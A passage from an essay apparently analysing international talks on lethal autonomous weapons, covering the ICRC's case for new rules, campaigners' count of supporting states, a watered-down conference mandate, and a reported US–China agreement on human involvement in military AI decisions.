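The ICRC's side of this argument seems stronger. Existing law already forbids a commander to send a robot into a crowded market, but it doesn't limit how many hours a robot may search, and Wood and Sparrow disagree about what a commander has to know when launching one. If each state answers such questions for itself, the army that wants to use the weapon also decides whether its use is legal. New rules could settle some of these questions in advance, and the ICRC adds that they would spare developers costly redesigns.

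#### Counting the supporters

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to negotiating" one. According to Edwards, the campaign also claims 130 supporters worldwide and only about a dozen opponents, including the United States, Russia and Israel. A state open to talks may not sign the result, so these totals probably exaggerate how many would join a strict treaty, but there is little doubt that most states want binding rules.

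The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". It is at least a small step, because the experts may now draft an instrument and not just its elements. The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down". The critics have the stronger case, since Russia and the United States can each block a binding protocol in 2028, just as they could in 2026.

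Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. States negotiated the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines that way, and the United States and Russia never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could have stricter rules and might make it harder for companies in member countries to sell drones that find and attack people on their own. It would not restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons first unless the stigma of using them affected those armies too.

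### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States has been more willing to discuss human control with China. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. If Bessent's account is accurate, two of the leading military powers accept the principle, which is some progress. But an officer who approves 40 targets in ten minutes is "involved" in every decision, so both governments could keep the promise without giving officers more time to review each target.
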